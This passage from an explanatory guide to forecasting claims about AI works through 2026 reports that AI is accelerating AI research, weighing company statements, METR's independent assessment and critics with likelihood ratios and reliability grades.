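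The models estimated a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, because the industry's forecasts agreed. It took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Analysts who study the same advance sales and earlier films can all be wrong together, so a dozen matching forecasts deserve far less weight than a dozen independent ones.

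*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a simpler mistake. A model had to answer a question about an academic programme called MATS. After a news search, it took MATS to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer accordingly.

### Do the checks improve forecasts?

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes a language model follow nearly the procedure described here. The model first works out a base probability, using a statistical formula if one fits. It then looks for factors that might change this number and applies two checks. The scope check removes any factor that the base probability already includes. In the release example, if all 20 past releases had followed stories about failed tests, the 10% would already account for the newspaper story. The independence check merges factors that have the same underlying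 cause. The model then gives each remaining factor a ratio, and the system multiplies the odds by these ratios.

On questions from two prediction markets, GPT-5.4 scored 0.123 and 0.087 with this procedure (lower is better), compared with 0.134 and 0.103 when it searched and then chose a probability in prose. With the procedure, it also beat the market prices on both sets of questions.

Cao and colleagues removed one step at a time to see which ones mattered. The full procedure scored 0.076. Removing either the scope check or the independence check gave 0.082, and adding percentage points instead of multiplying odds gave 0.081. The full procedure scored best, but the test covered only 37 events, so the differences could easily be luck.

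Most of the accuracy came from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a figure such as a share price would pass a threshold, it scored 0.098 alone and 0.094 with the news factors added. But share prices have a long history and well-tested formulas. Few claims about AI have either, so their base rates will be less accurate, and news can improve or distort the forecast more.

A language model later reviewed the factors on share-price questions. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and that GPT-5.4 had more often overstated their size than understated it. This verdict is less reliable because the reviewing model had access to how prices had moved, but it fits the pattern in the small models and is a good reason to move a first guess at a ratio slightly towards 1.

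### Scoring the forecasts and the grades

After a year, some claims will have passed their deadlines, and the searcher can calculate a Brier score. The score means little until it is compared with the score from using the base rates alone, because rare events are easy to score well on. Anyone who answers 5% to a long list of events, of which 5% happen, will score about 0.05 without any skill. If the searcher's final forecasts score worse than the base rates, as Lu and Zhang's models did, reading the news made them less accurate.

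The score should be an average over all the questions, since a median hides the worst mistakes. Lu writes that expert forecasters far outperformed o3, with a score of 0.0225 against 0.135. But 0.0225 appears to be the experts' median score on single questions, while o3's figure is an average. The experts were usually close to right but occasionally very wrong, and their average on about half of the questions was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's.

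Grades need a score of their own. Suppose a log contains 107 settled claims, including the 40 asserted ones from the earlier example.

| Grade | Claims settled | Held up | Share | Plausible range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 12 | 12 | 100% | 76–100% |
| Documented | 25 | 21 | 84% | 65–94% |
| Asserted | 40 | 26 | 65% | 50–78% |
| Speculative | 30 | 9 | 30% | 17–48% |

The grades are in the right order, so they carry information. But the ranges for documented and asserted claims overlap, so this log can't yet show that documented claims are more reliable. If a verified claim fails, the searcher should check the grading first, because the test may have verified something narrower than the claim.

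The searcher can turn these shares into likelihood ratios if the log also contains the forecasts from before each report arrived. Suppose those earlier forecasts for the 40 asserted claims averaged 40% and were about right. The odds were 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, before the reports and 0.65 / 0.35, or 1.86, after them. Dividing 1.86 by 0.67 gives a ratio of about 2.8. With the plausible range of 50% to 78%, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.3. That range is wide, but it is based on a record rather than a guess. The ratio is an average over many kinds of claim, so a particular report may deserve a much higher or lower one.

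If the searcher fills in the table too early, the sources will look more reliable than they are. A claim that a product will come out by a certain date can be marked true on the day of release, but it can't be marked false until the deadline passes. The searcher can remove this bias by counting only claims whose deadlines have passed, including those that came true early.

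## A worked case: the 2026 reports that AI is speeding up AI research

Between September and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described how much AI was helping them build AI. News coverage largely combined their figures into a single story, that AI is speeding up AI research. This claim matters for almost any AI forecast, because progress could keep accelerating if models help produce better models. AI companies call this recursive self-improvement.

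### Three claims in one headline

A searcher first splits the story into claims that somebody could check:

1. In September 2026, AI wrote more than half of the new code at two or more of the three companies.
2. In October 2026, AI agents at one or more of the companies completed, without help, at least 40% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received.
3. In the year to October 2026, AI's help made models improve at least 1.5 times as fast as they would have without it, at two or more of the companies.

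The third claim needs a threshold because almost any useful tool speeds up research a little. It is also the hardest to check, since nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved that year without Claude. The nearest substitute is to compare the pace of progress with earlier years and ask what else changed.

### More code, but how much more research?

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

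Outsiders can't count either company's code, so both figures rest on the companies' own word. The first claim is still nearly certain, because two rivals reported it separately, one of them in a document that exposes it to lawsuits, and the threshold is only half. The exact share is less certain. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gave 80% and The Decoder gave over 90%, apparently from the same Anthropic post, *When AI builds itself*. If the threshold had been 85%, the answer would have depended on which outlet the searcher read.

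Code is a poor measure of research, though. In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa reached a higher figure in July 2026, after Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that a line of code was worth as much as before. Under a standard economic formula, their output would then be 2.83 times its earlier level (8 to the power of one half). METR (2026) published the calculation, but others at METR disagree with it.

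The same formula gives a speed-up of 6.7 for 45 times as much code. But if every result needs a fixed mix of code and thought, researchers who spent half their time coding can at most double their output, and most of the extra code adds nothing. The 45-fold increase is therefore consistent with either a speed-up of less than 2 or one of nearly 7, so it is weak evidence for the third claim.

### What the agents completed

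*Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That average covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported both results, which is fairer than reporting only one.

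An earlier post in the same series, from 6 September, explains how OpenAI measured success up to July. An AI classifier judged each session, and the company left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Outsiders can't inspect the sessions, so the 46% is asserted.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The doubling understates how much the agents improved if researchers handed over harder work in October than in March, and overstates it if they had learned which jobs agents do well. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem.

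In September, Anthropic used a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, so the estimate only weakly supports claims about unaided work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings and may have favoured Claude. Any such bias casts more doubt on the 26% figure than on the increase, because it presumably affected the February figure too.

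The second claim is probably true, perhaps 85% likely, because the company that holds the records reported a figure above the threshold. A headline such as "AI now does research on its own" would need much more evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models in a test of real work met the standard that the research group behind the test expects of its employees.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

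The most important evidence for the third claim is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because METR's staff saw data that the company doesn't publish. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

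METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

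METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, other causes account for 20% of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one. Progress was therefore about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI (1.9 / 1.18). Starting from 1.4 instead of 1.9 gives about 1.3. The claim's threshold of 1.5 lies between these two results.

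An independent evaluation would normally be graded "verified", but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a chart of the index, and outsiders have refitted the trend, so the faster rise is documented. AI's contribution to that rise is only asserted, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

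### Other possible causes

A lab can speed up for reasons other than AI helping with its research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. In November 2026, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that this acceleration was mostly OpenAI's and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Nobody credited the first doubling to AI agents, which were too weak at the time, so the second may have come from Anthropic adopting the same change in training methods a year later.

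METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration. It disagrees about what has kept the pace up since then, and most of the evidence on that is redacted.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a different pattern also fits it well: a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, then growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it made progress about 1.4 times as fast, slightly below the threshold.

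Computing power is a less likely explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. But METR and Kaplan both relied on Anthropic's records, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. Kaplan's statement also leaves open whether people or AI found the better algorithms.

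Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times faster. Research progress speeds up less than staff do, because researchers still have to wait for experiments that use scarce computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff would have to work about 5 times faster to double the rate of progress, while an earlier estimate by Anthropic implied roughly 40 times. A 12-fold speed-up would therefore more than double progress if Redwood's estimate is right, but would fall far short of doubling it if Anthropic's is.

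Self-reports may be badly wrong, too. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers felt faster with AI but were slower. METR (2026) tried to update the result and thinks programmers probably save more time with AI now. But many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so METR called its new data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

Random assignment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more with that task. However, the experiment did not compare working with AI to working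 without it, and most research goals are harder to measure than a script's running time.

### Google's two statements

Google DeepMind's October report is the main evidence against the third claim. According to Decrypt, the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

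*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) reports an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both statements could be true, even though they look contradictory. The October report was about scores, while the interview was at least partly about how quickly Google releases models, and a company can release models more often without its scores rising faster. AI could also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, if more human work would have kept the same pace. The pace may also have changed since the report, but a few weeks is a short time for that to happen.

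Both statements come from the same company, so they belong in one group. The October report deserves more weight because Google measured something over many months, while Kavukcuoglu gave a judgement about causes. A searcher should not simply keep the newer or more convenient statement. Considering the company's motives doesn't show which statement to trust, since a company may want to look advanced to investors and unthreatening to regulators.

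### The grades

"None" in this table means that the item has practically no bearing on the claim.

| Item | Origin | 1. Most code | 2. Unaided tasks | 3. Faster because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's September post: Claude led 26% of research and development | Anthropic | None | Asserted, weakly for | Speculative, for |
| Anthropic's October filing: over 90% of code | Anthropic | Asserted, for | None | Speculative, for |
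| OpenAI's September and November posts: tasks completed | OpenAI | None | Asserted, for | Speculative, for |
| Google DeepMind's October report: no significant speed-up | Google | Asserted, for | None: concerns Google's code changes | Asserted, against |
| Kavukcuoglu's November interview | Google | None | None | Asserted, for |
| METR's assessment | Anthropic's data, METR's judgement | None | None: gives no completion rate | Documented for a faster index, asserted for the cause |
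| METR's pilot experiment | METR | None | None: people took part | Documented for one task, speculative for the claim |
| Kaplan's December post | Anthropic | None | None | Asserted that algorithms mattered most, speculative that AI found them |

The filing's 90% figure is as good as most of the evidence in the table, but it supports the third claim only speculatively, because inferring faster progress from code takes a chain of guesses. OpenAI similarly warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures on code and experiments.

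News coverage adds almost nothing to the table. Within five days, METR's assessment had prompted articles by Scripps News (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) and Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), as well as those by Bot Mutiny and Cotra. They all count as one item. METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on the same access, so its finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold is part of that item too.

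OpenAI's September post likewise led to Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI had reported 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The eWeek article usefully cautions that this figure shows how much work researchers hand over to agents, not how many researchers agents could replace.

### Updating the third claim

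The starting probability should leave out everything in the table. Epoch AI's comparison covers about four years and contains one sharp acceleration, which suggests a base rate of roughly 25% a year. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but there is little else to use. Researchers now use agents every day, so suppose AI's help would be the main cause of 60% of such accelerations by 2026. The starting probability is then 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%.

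Some specialists had also started with low expectations. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also argues that anyone surprised by METR's assessment had ignored earlier hints, including Anthropic's own estimate, six weeks before, of at least 1.5 times. That estimate comes from Anthropic's data, so it can't also raise the starting probability.

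The ratios below are illustrations, and the odds method does the rest.

| Group of evidence | Cautious ratio | Generous ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data, including METR's assessment and Kaplan's post | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI's two posts | 1.2 | 2 |
| Google's October report | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Google's interview, given the October report | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| METR's pilot experiment | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| All ratios multiplied | 1.45 | 18.7 |
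| **Probability, starting from 15%** | **20%** | **77%** |

Most of the gap comes from the first row. A cautious reader might expect an assessment like METR's in 60 of 100 cases where the claim is true and in 30 of 100 where it is false, a ratio of 2. The second figure is as high as 30 because a new training method can also double a company's pace. A generous reader trusts METR's judgement of the evidence it couldn't publish, lowers the 30 to 10 and gets a ratio of 6. Neither reader goes much higher, because the assessment covers one company and the claim requires two.

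The two readers also treat Google differently. The cautious reader's two ratios for Google multiply to 0.55, so Google's statements together count against the claim. The generous reader's multiply to 1.2, because Google could be the one company of the three that hasn't sped up.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds from the two readings gives a probability of about 48%, a large rise from 15% but still close to even. Starting from 30% would have given 38% and 89% under the two readings. For a claim about Anthropic alone, METR's assessment would deserve a larger likelihood ratio and Google's statements hardly any weight, so the probability would be higher under both readings.

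### What headlines alone would suggest

Someone who read only headlines might have noticed seven that seemed to support the third claim: Anthropic's 26% and 90%, OpenAI's 46%, three about METR's assessment and one about Kavukcuoglu's interview. If they gave each headline a ratio of 3 and multiplied the ratios, their probability for the claim would rise from 15% to more than 99%. Someone who saw only Decrypt's headline about Google and gave it a ratio of 0.3 would have lowered their probability to 5%.

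Headlines also leave out conditions. Scripps News reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is close to METR's main estimate, but it omits that the estimate was for well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz's title adds a prediction about 2027, and Cotra's subtitle mentions superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Those are separate, speculative claims, like Christiano's warning of a takeover.

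In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who researches AI forecasting, usefully separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He became much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second, because shortages of computing power could still slow research later. He also notes that people who doubt AI caused the recent acceleration still have to explain it. One possible explanation is that the same effort now produces more progress than before, which would also make a later acceleration somewhat more likely.

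### Observations that would change the answer most

A second outside assessment, at OpenAI or Google and with similar access, would help most because the claim needs two companies. If it found that AI had made progress at least 1.5 times as fast, a reasonable likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the forecast from 48% to 82%. If it found little effect, a ratio of 0.3 would lower the forecast to 22%. Anthropic could publish METR's reasons for the 80% now, which would be nearly as useful, although it says the removed information could help its competitors.

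The trend in 2027 could separate the two main explanations. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's scores rose at a roughly constant new rate after its jump in 2024. If a training method also caused Anthropic's acceleration, Anthropic's pace should level off too. If AI systems doing research are the cause, the pace should increase again as the models improve, unless ideas become harder to find at the same rate. A steady rise in Google's index through 2027, despite much better agents, would count against the third claim.

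However, those indexes may stop working. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its models already score near the maximum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. The indexes could therefore level off only because the tests have no harder questions.

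Pretraining loss shows no sign of reaching such a ceiling. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before the stage that teaches it to reason at length. OpenAI published its record of this measure in November, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. If loss starts to fall faster than its earlier trend, a late switch to reasoning training can't be the explanation, and the case that AI contributed becomes stronger. If loss keeps to its trend while benchmark scores accelerate, that would fit the switch to reasoning training better, though AI may be helping more with the reasoning stage.
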